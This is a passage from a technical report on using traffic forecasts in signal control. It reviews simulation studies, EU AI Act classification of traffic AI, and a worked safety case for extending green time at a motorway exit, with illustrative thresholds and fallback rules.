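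These tests replayed processed speed data, in which the original gaps and some turning restrictions are no longer visible. Nobody drove the chosen routes, so the data don't reflect how speeds would have changed if a rule had sent thousands of drivers the same way.

### Gains in simulation

Several simulation studies do report gains from looking ahead. How much they say about forecasts depends on what each one compared.

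The cleanest comparison is between models that predict how queues respond to signals. In *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks to predict the queues that would follow each possible signal choice when a crash or stalled vehicle blocks lanes. On a simulated network of 21 junctions, their controller cut travel time by 13% compared with max-pressure using the same measurements. They then replaced only the learned model, keeping the same measurements, planning method and objective. With conventional store-and-forward models, which treat each road as a store of vehicles that empties at a set rate on green, travel time rose by 31% to 34%.

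Errors in a conventional planner's queue model could therefore easily outweigh the benefit of a slightly better demand forecast. This fits the Xuancheng result, where the planner's and simulator's results differed even though both were store-and-forward models. The incident test made the controller's task easier in one respect, because the controller received the location of each incident and the number of blocked lanes as soon as the incident began. The controller also used single predictions, so the test doesn't evaluate prediction intervals.

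Chandra and colleagues tested the use of uncertainty in a system they published in February 2026. They trained its controller on a simulated grid of 16 junctions by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in simulation. The controller's inputs include the forecast for each junction and the forecast's uncertainty. They count a run as safe, without considering crashes, if the average queue is at most 50 vehicles, the longest wait is at most 120 seconds and traffic flow is at least 80% of a baseline.

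| Controller | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 58% |
| Max-pressure | 72% |
| Best competing learned controller | 86% |
| Full system | 95.2% |
| Full system without uncertainty as an input | 88.0% |
| Full system without its safety constraint | 71.4% |

The full system's lead over max-pressure is weak evidence that uncertainty helps, because the system also has a safety constraint and a learned traffic model. Removing only the uncertainty lowered the share of safe runs by 7 percentage points, which is direct evidence that a controller can use it. Removing the constraint lowered the share by 24 points, so the constraint matters far more for safety.

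The experiment doesn't show that the uncertainty has to be calibrated. The one variant that fell clearly short of 90% coverage, at 87.2%, also had less accurate forecasts, so its lower share of safe runs (90.8%) can't be attributed to calibration alone. A fair test would give the controller the same forecasts with correct and incorrect interval widths. Chandra and colleagues also acknowledge that their grid is small.

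In *FutureLight*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a learned controller estimates of when each vehicle will reach each lane, based on the planned routes that navigation services have for many drivers. In their example, two vehicles are waiting to go north–south and one to go east–west, so an ordinary controller would serve the north–south pair. But if four more east–west vehicles will arrive within 30 seconds, serving east–west is the better choice. They report that the arrival estimates consistently improve control in simulation.

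Xu and colleagues argue that ordinary traffic forecasts are too coarse for signal control because they give averages over several minutes. The Xuancheng controller had this problem, and had to spread each minute's forecast arrivals evenly over five-second steps. The gains from using planned routes show that advance knowledge can help a controller designed to use it, but planned routes are closer to perfect information than to a statistical forecast. A real city would know the routes only of drivers who share them, and some of those drivers would change their routes.

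In the largest of these simulations, Rimoldi, Cenedese and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven generalized perimeter control*, controlled 47 junctions in a model of Zürich through an evening peak with more than 170,000 vehicles. Average travel time fell 18%, from 45.2 minutes with fixed signals to 37.1 with their method. However, they gave the controller the demand as a known quantity, so they didn't test a demand forecast. Fixed timings are also a weak baseline. In Xuancheng, max-pressure control cut queues by 20% compared with fixed timings, without any forecast. Conventional predictive control, a stronger baseline, averaged 38.5 minutes in Zürich, and the new method improved on that by about 4%.

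A result from one network may not hold on another. *LightSim* (2026) ran five simple controllers on simulated street networks from six cities. Max-pressure came first in four of them, but other controllers won in Shanghai and San Francisco. The average correlation between the cities' controller rankings was 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An agency should run its comparison on its own network before relying on a gain reported from a grid.

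### Trials on real streets

Max-pressure control has had at least one trial on real streets. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2020 deployment at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, where the controller set the signals using crowdsourced measurements of delay. The largest reductions in delay on an approach ranged from 12% to 30%, so the average reduction must have been smaller. The controller reacted to delay that had already occurred, so the trial is evidence for responsive signals but did not test whether forecasts improve control. The review reports that large, long trials are scarce.

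The Delaware and Shanghai results described earlier don't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the rest of the system. A city could measure the forecast's effect by switching only the forecast on and off, for example in randomly chosen weeks, while leaving everything else running.

Such a trial takes longer than a simulation, because a simulation can replay the same morning under both settings, while a street trial has to compare different mornings. If total queues vary by 15% from day to day, measuring the forecast's effect to within 3 percentage points takes about 190 weekdays with the forecast and 190 without, or a year and a half in all. Measuring it to within 6 points takes about 96 weekdays in total. A trial of a few weeks could detect only very large effects.

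### Forecasts in the hands of operators

In a control room, a forecast's value also depends on how operators use it. An operator may ignore an 8% chance of spillback because it sounds small, even though the cost-loss rule in the earlier example favours diverting traffic above 5%. Another may divert traffic whenever the forecast interval is wide. Simulations with automatic controllers can't show either behaviour.

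An agency can use recorded rush hours to test whether the forecast improves control before it influences any traffic. Each operator would work through perhaps 40 of them, half shown with a single queue forecast and half with the probability that the queue exceeds the available space. A second group of operators would see the same cases with the displays swapped, so that differences in difficulty between cases don't favor either display. The agency would score each decision by the delay a simulator predicts for it, since the records show only what happened under the action taken at the time.

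The test should include the camera images and incident reports that operators normally see, and some mornings when the forecast was badly wrong, to show whether operators notice. Their decisions should be compared with those from the cost-loss rule, applied automatically to the same probabilities. If operators do better than the rule, they are adding information of their own that would be lost by automating the decision. If they do worse, the agency should check the display and the training before blaming the forecast.

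## Establishing what harm the system could do and which rules apply

The control tests measured delay, lateness and queue length, but not injuries. A forecast that saves time on average can still endanger people on a particular evening. An agency should work out how that could happen before it connects a forecast to signals or lanes. In the European Union, its findings also help determine which legal duties apply.

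### From a wrong forecast to an injury

A wrong forecast can hurt someone only if a person or a controller acts on it and nothing catches the error in time. The figures in these examples are invented.

Suppose a motorway exit has room for 40 vehicles before the signal at its end, and 10 are waiting. The forecast is 20 vehicles a minute, and the controller gives the exit just enough green time to serve them. If 30 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute and reaches the motorway in three minutes. A driver at 65 mph who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs nearly 200 metres to stop. If the queue ends just past a bend, the driver may not see it from that far away. A controller that measures the queue every 30 seconds has time to lengthen the green, but one that picks a new plan every 15 minutes does not.

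An ambulance can be late because a dispatcher trusted a travel time that was too short, or because badly timed signals filled the road ahead of it. If the forecast is 8 minutes for one crew and 9 for another, the dispatcher sends the first. If that trip takes 14 minutes and the other would have taken 9, the patient waits five minutes longer than necessary. Counted in vehicle-minutes, this is the same loss as one second for each of 300 cars. The diversion example measured every loss in vehicle-minutes, which is reasonable only when delay is the only harm. Where someone could die, the agency needs a separate limit on that risk, which time saved elsewhere can't justify exceeding.

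Some motorways open the hard shoulder to traffic at busy times. A forecast that traffic flow will break down can be right about demand and still lead to a crash if a stalled car is standing on the shoulder when it opens. Better calibration would not help, because the forecast doesn't cover obstructions. Staff have to check the whole length of the shoulder before it opens, either by camera or with a detector that can pick up stationary vehicles, as some types of radar can.

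In an evacuation, the danger is being unable to leave. If planners expect 1,200 vehicles an hour on a road that can carry 1,500, but 2,000 arrive, 500 vehicles are waiting after an hour. In a single lane, at 7.5 metres each, they form a queue almost four kilometres long. Drivers in the queue may be unable to turn round if the fire or flood moves towards them.

Most forecast errors only waste time, such as when a message sign is wrong by five minutes or a side street gets a green light with nobody on it. But delay can become dangerous when a queue blocks a junction that emergency vehicles use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that a malfunction in an AI traffic control system that communicates with road users could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances and make accidents more likely at busy junctions.

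### What the signal controller prevents

Forecasting software normally sends its request to a controller in a roadside cabinet, which applies its own limits before it changes any lamp. A minimum green stops the signal from changing back before the first drivers have reacted. The yellow must be long enough for a driver either to stop or to reach the junction. A common formula for its length is

reaction time + speed / (2 × deceleration).

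At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a yellow light needs to last 3.2 seconds, assuming drivers take one second to react and brake at 3 metres per second squared. American rules call for 3 to 6 seconds, while Britain fixes the period at 3. A short all-red time then lets the last vehicle clear the junction. A vehicle 6 metres long has to travel 24 metres to clear an 18-metre junction, which takes 1.8 seconds at 30 mph. Pedestrians need about 13 seconds to cross a 14-metre road at the walking speed that American engineers assume.

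A separate device guards against faults in the controller itself. American engineers call it a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. It measures the voltage on the lamp circuits and holds a list of movements that may have green together. If two conflicting movements both have green, it overrides the controller within about half a second and sets the junction to flashing lights. It doesn't use the signal plan, so a bad forecast can't affect it.

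These protections work only while the forecasting software can't change them, so a builder should confirm that it has no permission to edit the minimum times or the list of compatible movements.

| Danger | Protection below the forecast | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic gets green together | Conflict monitor | Drivers misjudge the flashing signals that follow |
| A vehicle or pedestrian is caught in the junction | Yellow, all-red and pedestrian clearance times | Someone enters on red or walks unusually slowly |
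| A queue reaches the motorway | None in a basic controller; a detector on the exit can force a longer green | The road beyond the signal is full too |
| An ambulance is stuck | Signal priority for emergency vehicles | The ambulance can't get through the queue to the signal |
| A lane opens with a stopped vehicle in it | Camera check and closed-lane signals | A vehicle stops just after the check |
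| An evacuation route fills | None in the controller | Vehicles are already committed to the road |

The controller protects people inside the junction for a few seconds at a time, but the dangers in the last four rows build up over minutes and across several roads, and may do so even when every signal on the street is showing a legal green.

### A signal failure in Maryland

In November 2009, the central computer that coordinated about 750 traffic signals in Montgomery County, Maryland, broke down. The signals kept working, but without the timings that favour commuters at rush hour, and drivers had two days of severe delays. The computer coordinated timings that engineers had already stored, so forecasting played no part in the failure.

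The local equipment kept the junctions running but couldn't keep traffic moving. A city that stops using a forecast to control traffic could have the same problem, so its fallback signal timings have to suit the rush hour as well as the middle of the night.

Harm from a wrong forecast would be harder to recognise afterwards than a computer failure. The signal lamps would have worked, the conflict monitor would have recorded no fault, and the crash might have happened a mile away on the motorway. To find the cause, investigators would need records of the forecast, the action it led to and the queue that followed.

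### When EU law treats traffic AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

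The exception matters for signal control because vendors usually sell these systems as a way to cut delay. A vendor's "optimisation" label doesn't settle whether the exception applies. Somebody has to work out what a failure would do, which means tracing the paths to harm.

The European Commission adds another condition in its draft guidelines. The system is high-risk under this heading only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. The relevant list of services excludes traffic management by public bodies if it is not an essential part of their general activity. Two cities could therefore run the same signal software on similar streets and have different legal duties, even though a queue on a motorway exit is equally dangerous in both. Outsiders may also be unable to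 tell which city is covered, because a critical entity does not have to tell its suppliers that it is one.

The draft gives five road-traffic examples that count as high-risk:

- a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights accordingly
- a control system that communicates with road users, gives some of them priority and tells them how long a light will stay red
- a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides
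- a system that links water levels to lock management for road traffic when there is a risk of flooding
- a real-time translation tool for control-room staff, drivers and passengers

Two examples fall outside: a platform that analyses live data to improve traffic flow but doesn't directly trigger changes that could affect safety, and predictive maintenance when it is only one precaution among several.

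The examples are hard to reconcile. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission counts detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function if skipping the work could lead directly to physical harm. It also excludes tools that are "merely supportive", yet includes the translation tool. A builder should treat the examples as strong hints about similar systems and be careful about applying them to others.

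### Three uses under the draft

| Use of the forecast | Likely classification, if the operator is a critical entity | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller information | Not high-risk | The information guides people out of danger |
| Advice to operators | Depends on the action advised | The advice is meant to prevent collisions, or a bad recommendation could cause them |
| Automatic signal changes | High-risk | The provider shows that it has no safety function and that a failure could not endanger anyone |

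A predicted travel time on a message sign resembles the excluded data platform, because it informs drivers but does not change the signals. However, the exception for dangerous failures could apply to a forecast used to tell residents which road to take out of a burning valley, because if it fails, people may drive into a traffic queue or the fire.

Advice to operators is the least clear of the three. A tool that recommends diversions only to reduce delay looks like optimisation. A tool that shows staff when to open a hard shoulder, or warns them that a queue is about to reach the motorway, is close to a safety function. Having an operator approve each action doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, because the Commission's draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

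The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work for a decision. According to the draft, the output must be a general input, such as background information, rather than a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case. "Divert now" is a recommendation. "12% chance of spillback at this junction in the next 15 minutes" leaves the choice to the operator, but it still evaluates a particular case. A provider who relied on the exemption for such a display would be taking a risk, particularly as the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly. The exemption is also unavailable to systems that profile people, which could include a forecast that uses personal data to predict where individual drivers will go.

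Automatic signal changes match the draft's example almost word for word. The conflict monitor gives a provider only a weak argument against high-risk classification. The Commission says that classification should take account of any backup that could prevent the harm, but it lists AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk even though conflict monitors are standard equipment. The monitor also does not prevent queues. A detector that forces the exit to clear before the queue reaches the motorway would support a better argument, but only for that one danger.

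Annex III covers ambulance dispatch in a separate entry from critical infrastructure, so the critical-entity condition doesn't apply. That entry covers AI used to dispatch emergency services or set their priority. A travel-time forecast used to choose which crew to send could therefore be high-risk even where the city's signal software is not. The Commission looks at the combined purpose of linked components, so supplying the forecast as a separate module would probably not avoid that classification.

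### Dates and the status of the guidelines

ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, reports that the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. ERTICO gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of a system that must meet these duties.

Under the European Parliament and Council's rules, systems already in service by December 2027 have to comply only after a significant change in design, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most road authorities are public, so the 2030 deadline covers most existing traffic control systems. Recalculating a conformal margin each month is unlikely to count as a significant change in design, but replacing a controller that reacts to queues with one that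 acts on forecasts might well count.

As far as public sources showed, the guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The European Commission published them on 19 May. Its service desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists 23 July as the end of the consultation and describes formal adoption as still to come. The law firm Slaughter and May says there is no formal timetable for adoption, though the Commission plans to adopt them before the rules take effect.

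The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which cover the general principles, will not be binding even in their final version, and they leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The draft also predates the new definition of a safety component. The draft limits the term to systems that perform one of six listed safety functions, while the law also covers systems whose failure would endanger people. A provider whose system performs none of the six functions should therefore still check whether its failure could endanger people.

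### Whether any duty requires calibrated uncertainty

Several of the duties for high-risk systems require information that a calibrated forecast would supply, although none of them mentions prediction intervals or calibration.

| Duty in the AI Act | What it requires | Bearing on a traffic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | The threshold could be coverage in each regime, or only an average error |
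| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Automatic records of events, which the provider keeps for at least six months | The log should include each interval, the action and the outcome |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it | A known loss of coverage near breakdown belongs here |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People who understand the system's limits and can disregard its output or stop it | Operators need to know when an interval is unreliable |
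| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Appropriate accuracy throughout the system's life, and resilience to errors and faults | The forecast must cope with drift and failed sensors |

Article 9 comes closest to requiring calibration, because it refers to probabilistic thresholds. But the provider chooses thresholds that suit the system's purpose. A provider could therefore set a limit on average error that must be met in 95 weeks out of 100, without calibrating any prediction intervals.

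The instructions for use may matter more in practice. A provider that gives operators a 90% upper bound is making a claim about accuracy, and coverage is the obvious measure of it. If the provider's own tests show 90% coverage overall but 60% when traffic is changing, then changing traffic is a foreseeable circumstance that affects accuracy, and leaving it out of the instructions would be hard to defend.

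A precise audit of a single sensor can take years of logs, so an agency that deletes its logs after six months, the legal minimum, won't have enough to check a difficult junction. The Act also doesn't require the logs to contain full forecast distributions, so the agency should ask for them.

Human oversight needs a different design for each use. An operator can consider a proposed diversion for a minute or two, but nobody can review a signal change every 30 seconds at hundreds of junctions, so oversight of signals depends on alarms and a quick way to return to stored plans. Article 15 supports this arrangement by listing backup and fail-safe plans as means of robustness. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to limit harmful feedback from the systems' own outputs, such as when a model is retrained on traffic that its forecasts diverted.

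Technical standards may eventually turn these general duties into tests. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. Until there is one for accuracy, providers have to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate and be ready to justify it to a regulator.

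### Rules for road authorities in the United States and England

American and English road authorities begin by assessing the project or the road, whether or not it involves AI. In the United States, federal regulations require a systems engineering analysis for intelligent transport projects that use money from the Highway Trust Fund. The agency has to define its requirements, compare alternative designs, identify standards and test procedures, and plan the resources for running the system. The depth of the analysis depends on the project's size. A forecast that changes signals would fit this process well, because the requirement could be specific, such as 95% coverage of the longest queue on each exit.

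National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major A-roads, requires a safety risk assessment for changes that could affect safety on its network. Its standard GG 104 says the assessment must cover road workers, road users and other people who could be affected. The requirement applies whether a hard shoulder is opened to traffic in response to a forecast or on a timetable, and whether or not the software counts as AI. GG 104 does not cover city streets, which belong to local authorities.

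Neither set of rules requires calibrated forecasts. Both start from the consequences of the particular project, which avoids the EU's difficult distinction between optimisation and safety. However, they leave more to the judgement of the engineers who write the requirements. Whichever rules apply, an agency that wants proven coverage at its most dangerous exits must write it into the contract, along with the right to see the stored forecasts.

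## Making the safety case and extending control in stages

Once an agency knows how a forecast could hurt someone, it still has to show that the risk is acceptable before connecting the forecast to a signal. The usual way to show this is with a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a defensible argument, backed by evidence, for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. The engineers who write it divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a maintenance log. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

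### Ten more seconds of green

The case below covers a single use of a forecast, lengthening the green light at one motorway exit by up to 10 seconds. All the figures are invented.

The exit has two lanes and room for 60 vehicles. Its signal runs on a 90-second cycle with 30 seconds of green, enough for 30 vehicles to get through. In a normal rush hour, 15 vehicles arrive each minute, and the queue reaches about 15 vehicles before each green.

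A queue detector sits where a queue of 35 vehicles would end. When stationary vehicles cover it, the controller ends the side street's green as soon as the minimum and pedestrian times allow, then holds the exit on green until the queue clears. In the worst surge the engineers consider, 30 vehicles arrive each minute and the back of the queue starts to move 40 seconds after the alarm. Another 20 vehicles join in that time, so the queue peaks at 55, five vehicles short of reaching the motorway.

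This protection needs no forecast, but it is disruptive. Clearing 55 vehicles while 30 a minute keep arriving takes nearly two minutes, and the side street stays on red throughout. The detector acts about 15 times a year, and the forecast is meant to reduce that number. Once per cycle, the software forecasts the longest exit queue in the next five minutes if the green stays at 30 seconds. If the 95% upper bound is above 35 vehicles, the software may request 5 or 10 more seconds, taken from the side street's green. With 10 more seconds, the exit can serve about 27 vehicles a minute instead of 20.

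The top claim is that a queue that a green light could have cleared will reach the motorway no more than once in 50 years, and that the queue on the side street will block the fire station there no more often than it does now. A longer green can't clear a queue when the road beyond the signal is full, so those queues need a separate claim and separate protection, such as queue warnings on the motorway.

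The claim applies only to one named version of the model, and only on weekdays when there are no roadworks or crashes at the exit and the queue detector has passed its morning test. The forecasting software must also be unable to change the controller's minimum times.

Protecting the fire station requires a limit on consecutive extensions as well as on each one. The side street has one lane, which discharges a vehicle every two seconds, so each 10-second extension can leave five more vehicles waiting there. Ten extensions in a row could add 50 vehicles, but the street has room for only 30 more. The controller therefore allows at most four in a row, then waits until the side street has cleared before allowing another.

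### Six sub-claims and the evidence for them

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Does a coverage test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the records represent this exit, including its surges | Sensor checks, a log of corrections, a count of recorded surges | No. A stuck sensor can even raise measured coverage |
| Model: the forecast separates rush hours that need more green from those that don't | Comparison with a historical average, tests with sensors hidden | No. A uselessly wide bound also has good coverage |
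| Calibration: the 95% bound holds in each group of conditions | Coverage by group on later data | Yes, in groups with enough scored outcomes |
| Control: extensions shorten the exit queue without blocking the fire station | Simulation, the perfect-information test, street trials, tests of the queue detector | No |
| Monitoring: any detected fault cancels the extension within one cycle | Deliberate faults on a test bench and on the live link | No |
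| People: staff know when to switch the forecast off, and can | Timed drills, records of overrides | No |

A forecast with perfect coverage would therefore support only one of the six sub-claims. The safety case depends most on the control row, because the queue detector has to work when everything else fails.

Paterson and colleagues draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows the assumptions as well as the claims and evidence. One assumption in their template is that the system's safety engineers identified the right requirements. If they overlooked the fire station, the junction could be unsafe even with a flawless case for the forecast. Similarly, a hazard missed at the design stage emerged during the deployment of an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

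### Applying AMLAS to a forecast

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building the machine learning part of a safety case. The 2025 account describes six stages, in which engineers define the component's role in the wider system, turn its safety requirements into ones that a model can meet or fail, and then gather evidence on the data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, lists 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

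The second stage, turning safety requirements into model requirements, is the hardest for a traffic forecast. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a car's stop-sign detector. Safety engineers require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. They combine this with limits on false detections and position errors to get a minimum score for the trained model. The model must also reach that score in rain, fog and glare.

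At the exit, the corresponding chain starts from a limit of one motorway queue in 50 years. If the queue detector and the green that follows fail once in 1,000 uses, the agency can accept 20 uses a year. The model must then give a 95% bound that holds in every group. The step from 20 uses a year to a 95% bound is hard to justify by calculation, because the number of uses depends on how the controller responds to the bound. Simulation is one of the checks AMLAS recommends. Engineers could simulate a forecast that is wrong exactly as often as the requirement permits, and count how often the queue detector acts.

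Car makers have a similar problem. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). That framework was written because nobody has done this conversion for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

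AMLAS fits a statistical forecast badly in several ways. Engineers can mark each answer from a stop sign detector right or wrong, because the sign is either in the frame or not. But a single queue that exceeds its 95% bound doesn't show that the bound was wrong. The requirement can apply only to groups of forecasts, so evidence accumulates much more slowly than it does for the detector.

The advice on data also needs care. AMLAS calls for enough examples of every class, and the stop-sign example uses equal numbers of each road sign. Extra surges in the training data may help a model learn to forecast them, but surges must be as frequent in the calibration data as they are on the street, or the margins will be wrong. AMLAS also recommends verification data with more difficult cases than usual. Suppose the bound covers 96% of ordinary mornings and 80% of those at risk of a surge. If one morning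 in ten is at risk, overall coverage is 94.4%. In a test set where half are at risk, overall coverage falls to 88%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged.

Paterson and colleagues also say AMLAS needs further work for some technologies, including graph neural networks, which many traffic forecasts use. They leave open how to define precise safety metrics and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

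### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions. It requires engineers to identify the hazards, decide what risk is tolerable and give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, the strictest. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns railways, gives the limits as fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours for SIL 2 and fewer than one per 100 million hours for SIL 4. The strict end of SIL 4 corresponds to about one failure in 100,000 years. The paper contrasts these rates with the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and concludes that AI falls far short.

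That comparison is between errors per prediction and dangerous failures per hour. At the exit, the software issues 40 bounds an hour, and queues should exceed about two of them. The top claim allows about two motorway queues in a million hours, a rate about a million times lower. Nearly all the exceedances are harmless, such as a queue of 22 when the bound was 20. Even so, no plausible improvement in coverage would make up that difference, so the claim has to rest on the queue detector and the limits.

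The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps to place the forecast in such an arrangement by sorting AI components according to how they affect safety and how well existing methods can check them. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It runs inside the safety function | A forecast is the only protection against a motorway queue |
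| B | Engineers use it only while developing the safety function | A model helps engineers choose where to put the queue detector |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A forecast makes the queue detector act less often |
| D | It can't affect the safety function | A forecast appears only on a public website |

The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which is the forecast's role at the exit. But level C also requires the risk to stay acceptable if the AI fails. The exit meets this condition because the queue detector acts 15 times a year without the forecast, below the limit of 20. If the detector acted 60 times a year without the forecast, the top claim would depend on the forecast and level C would not apply.

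The other scale has three classes. Existing standards are enough to check class I, class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. According to TR 5469, deep learning models will probably fall in class II or III. By contrast, engineers can use ordinary software checks on the code that calculates a conformal margin and the code that enforces the 10-second limit.

Adaptive intervals fit this scheme badly. In the report's example classification, AI at levels A to C may learn only during development, and AI at level D may learn in service. A method such as ACI changes its margins after every outcome, so the system in use gradually departs from the one engineers tested. Whether such an update counts as learning is debatable. Staff at the exit avoid the problem by keeping the margins fixed for a month at a time and testing each new set on recent data before releasing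 it.

IEC 61508 is being revised. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, when the 2010 edition was still the published one, according to a listing of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, but covers class II software only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

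The planned first part of that specification, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes requirements for non-AI safety functions that protect an AI system, as the queue detector does. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain worked examples but was still a committee draft in April 2026. An agency that signs a contract now may therefore have to write its own requirements for a class II forecast.

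### An illustrative acceptance table

These limits illustrate how an agency could set thresholds for the invented exit. They are not recommendations, and another exit would need its own limits.

| Check | Limit | Reason | Action on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 95% bound in the lowest group | At most 12 exceedances in 200 rush hours | The true rate is then below 10%, with 95% confidence | No extensions in that group |
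| Width, from the median forecast to the bound | 20 vehicles | With a wider bound, an ordinary queue of 15 would trigger requests | No extension in this cycle |
| Age of the newest data | 60 seconds | A surge could add 15 unseen vehicles in a minute | No extension until the data recover |
| Upstream sensors | All three reporting | The forecast could miss a surge | 5-second limit with one silent, no extension with two |
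| Queue detector | Passes its daily test | The main protection is gone | Fixed plan, with staff watching the exit by camera |
| Extensions in a row | Four | The side street could block the fire station | No extension until the side street clears |
| Exceedances in service | Three in 20 rush hours | Four or more would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time | Return to advice |
| Uses of the queue detector | 12 in a year | More would no longer rule out a rate above 20 a year | Return to advice and review the case |

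For the coverage checks, each rush hour counts as one case. The first limit leaves a gap between the bound's 5% target and the 10% that the agency will accept. With this gap, a forecast that is exactly right passes about 80% of the time. Without it, the forecast would almost never pass, because no test of reasonable length can show that a true rate of 5% is no higher than 5%. Groups with too few outcomes remain unproven, so they get no extensions either. The 5-second limit used when one sensor stops reporting must also pass its own coverage test, with that sensor's data hidden.

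The software can respond to old data within a cycle, but a loss of coverage takes weeks to show. If the exceedance rate rose from 5% to 20%, the monthly check would catch it in the first month only 59% of the time. The queue detector and the limits have to keep the junction safe until the loss is detected.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish this online monitoring, which compares a component's performance with its requirements, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes that could make the requirements themselves wrong. If a school opened on the side street, the pedestrian times could become too short even though every figure in the table stayed within its limit. So an engineer has to regularly review the site as well as the forecast.

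### Falling back without oscillating

The simplest fallback here is the normal signal plan without the extension. Each request for extra green is valid for only one cycle, so if the software crashes, loses its connection or stops itself because of a breach, the next exit green lasts 30 seconds. Nobody has to detect the failure or send a command. The cycle length stays at 90 seconds, so the signal stays coordinated with neighbouring signals.

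This plan is reactive because the queue detector can still interrupt it. If that detector fails, the junction switches to a fixed rush-hour plan, which needs no data but can't respond to a surge. Staff then watch the exit and put queue warnings on the motorway if necessary.

The reactive fallback works only if it starts early enough. TR 5469 points out that a system with inertia can continue into danger after the backup takes over, so the switch has to happen while the system can still reach a safe state. This is why the detector is placed to detect a queue of 35 vehicles. If it were placed at 45, the 20 vehicles that join before the queue moves would bring the queue to 65, and the last five would be on the motorway.

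Switching repeatedly between control with and without the forecast can be worse than staying with either. If the age of the data in five successive cycles is 55, 70, 50, 65 and 58 seconds, a single limit of 60 seconds switches the forecast on or off four times in six minutes. The remedy is a stricter condition for resuming the forecast than for stopping it. The forecast stops as soon as the data are more than 60 seconds old, but resumes only after they have been less than 30 seconds old for ten cycles. A sound forecast then sometimes goes unused for 15 minutes, which does little harm because the junction is acceptably safe without it.

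The forecast can also cause oscillation, because an extension shortens the queue, which lowers the forecast and ends the extension. To prevent this, the software bases the decision to stop on a forecast of the queue without the extension. It starts extending when the bound on that forecast is above 35 vehicles and stops when the bound has been below 25 for three cycles. The limit of four extensions in a row overrides this rule.

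### From past data to wider authority

Aviation has a precedent for starting with limited authority. The European regulator's first usable guidance on machine learning covered only applications that assist a human, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). A traffic control system could move beyond limited authority in five stages.

| Stage | What the forecast may do | Evidence to move up | Trigger to move down |
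|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Nothing | Coverage within limits, and shorter simulated queues than under the reactive plan | None; the builder revises a model that fails |
| Beside live operation | Nothing, but the software logs the requests it would have made | Coverage within limits over 200 live rush hours, and every deliberate fault cancels the request | Coverage below the limit, or a fault that goes unnoticed |
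| Advice to operators | Operators may allow extensions for 15 minutes at a time | Three months of better decisions than without the forecast, and successful drills | Operators approve requests without checking them |
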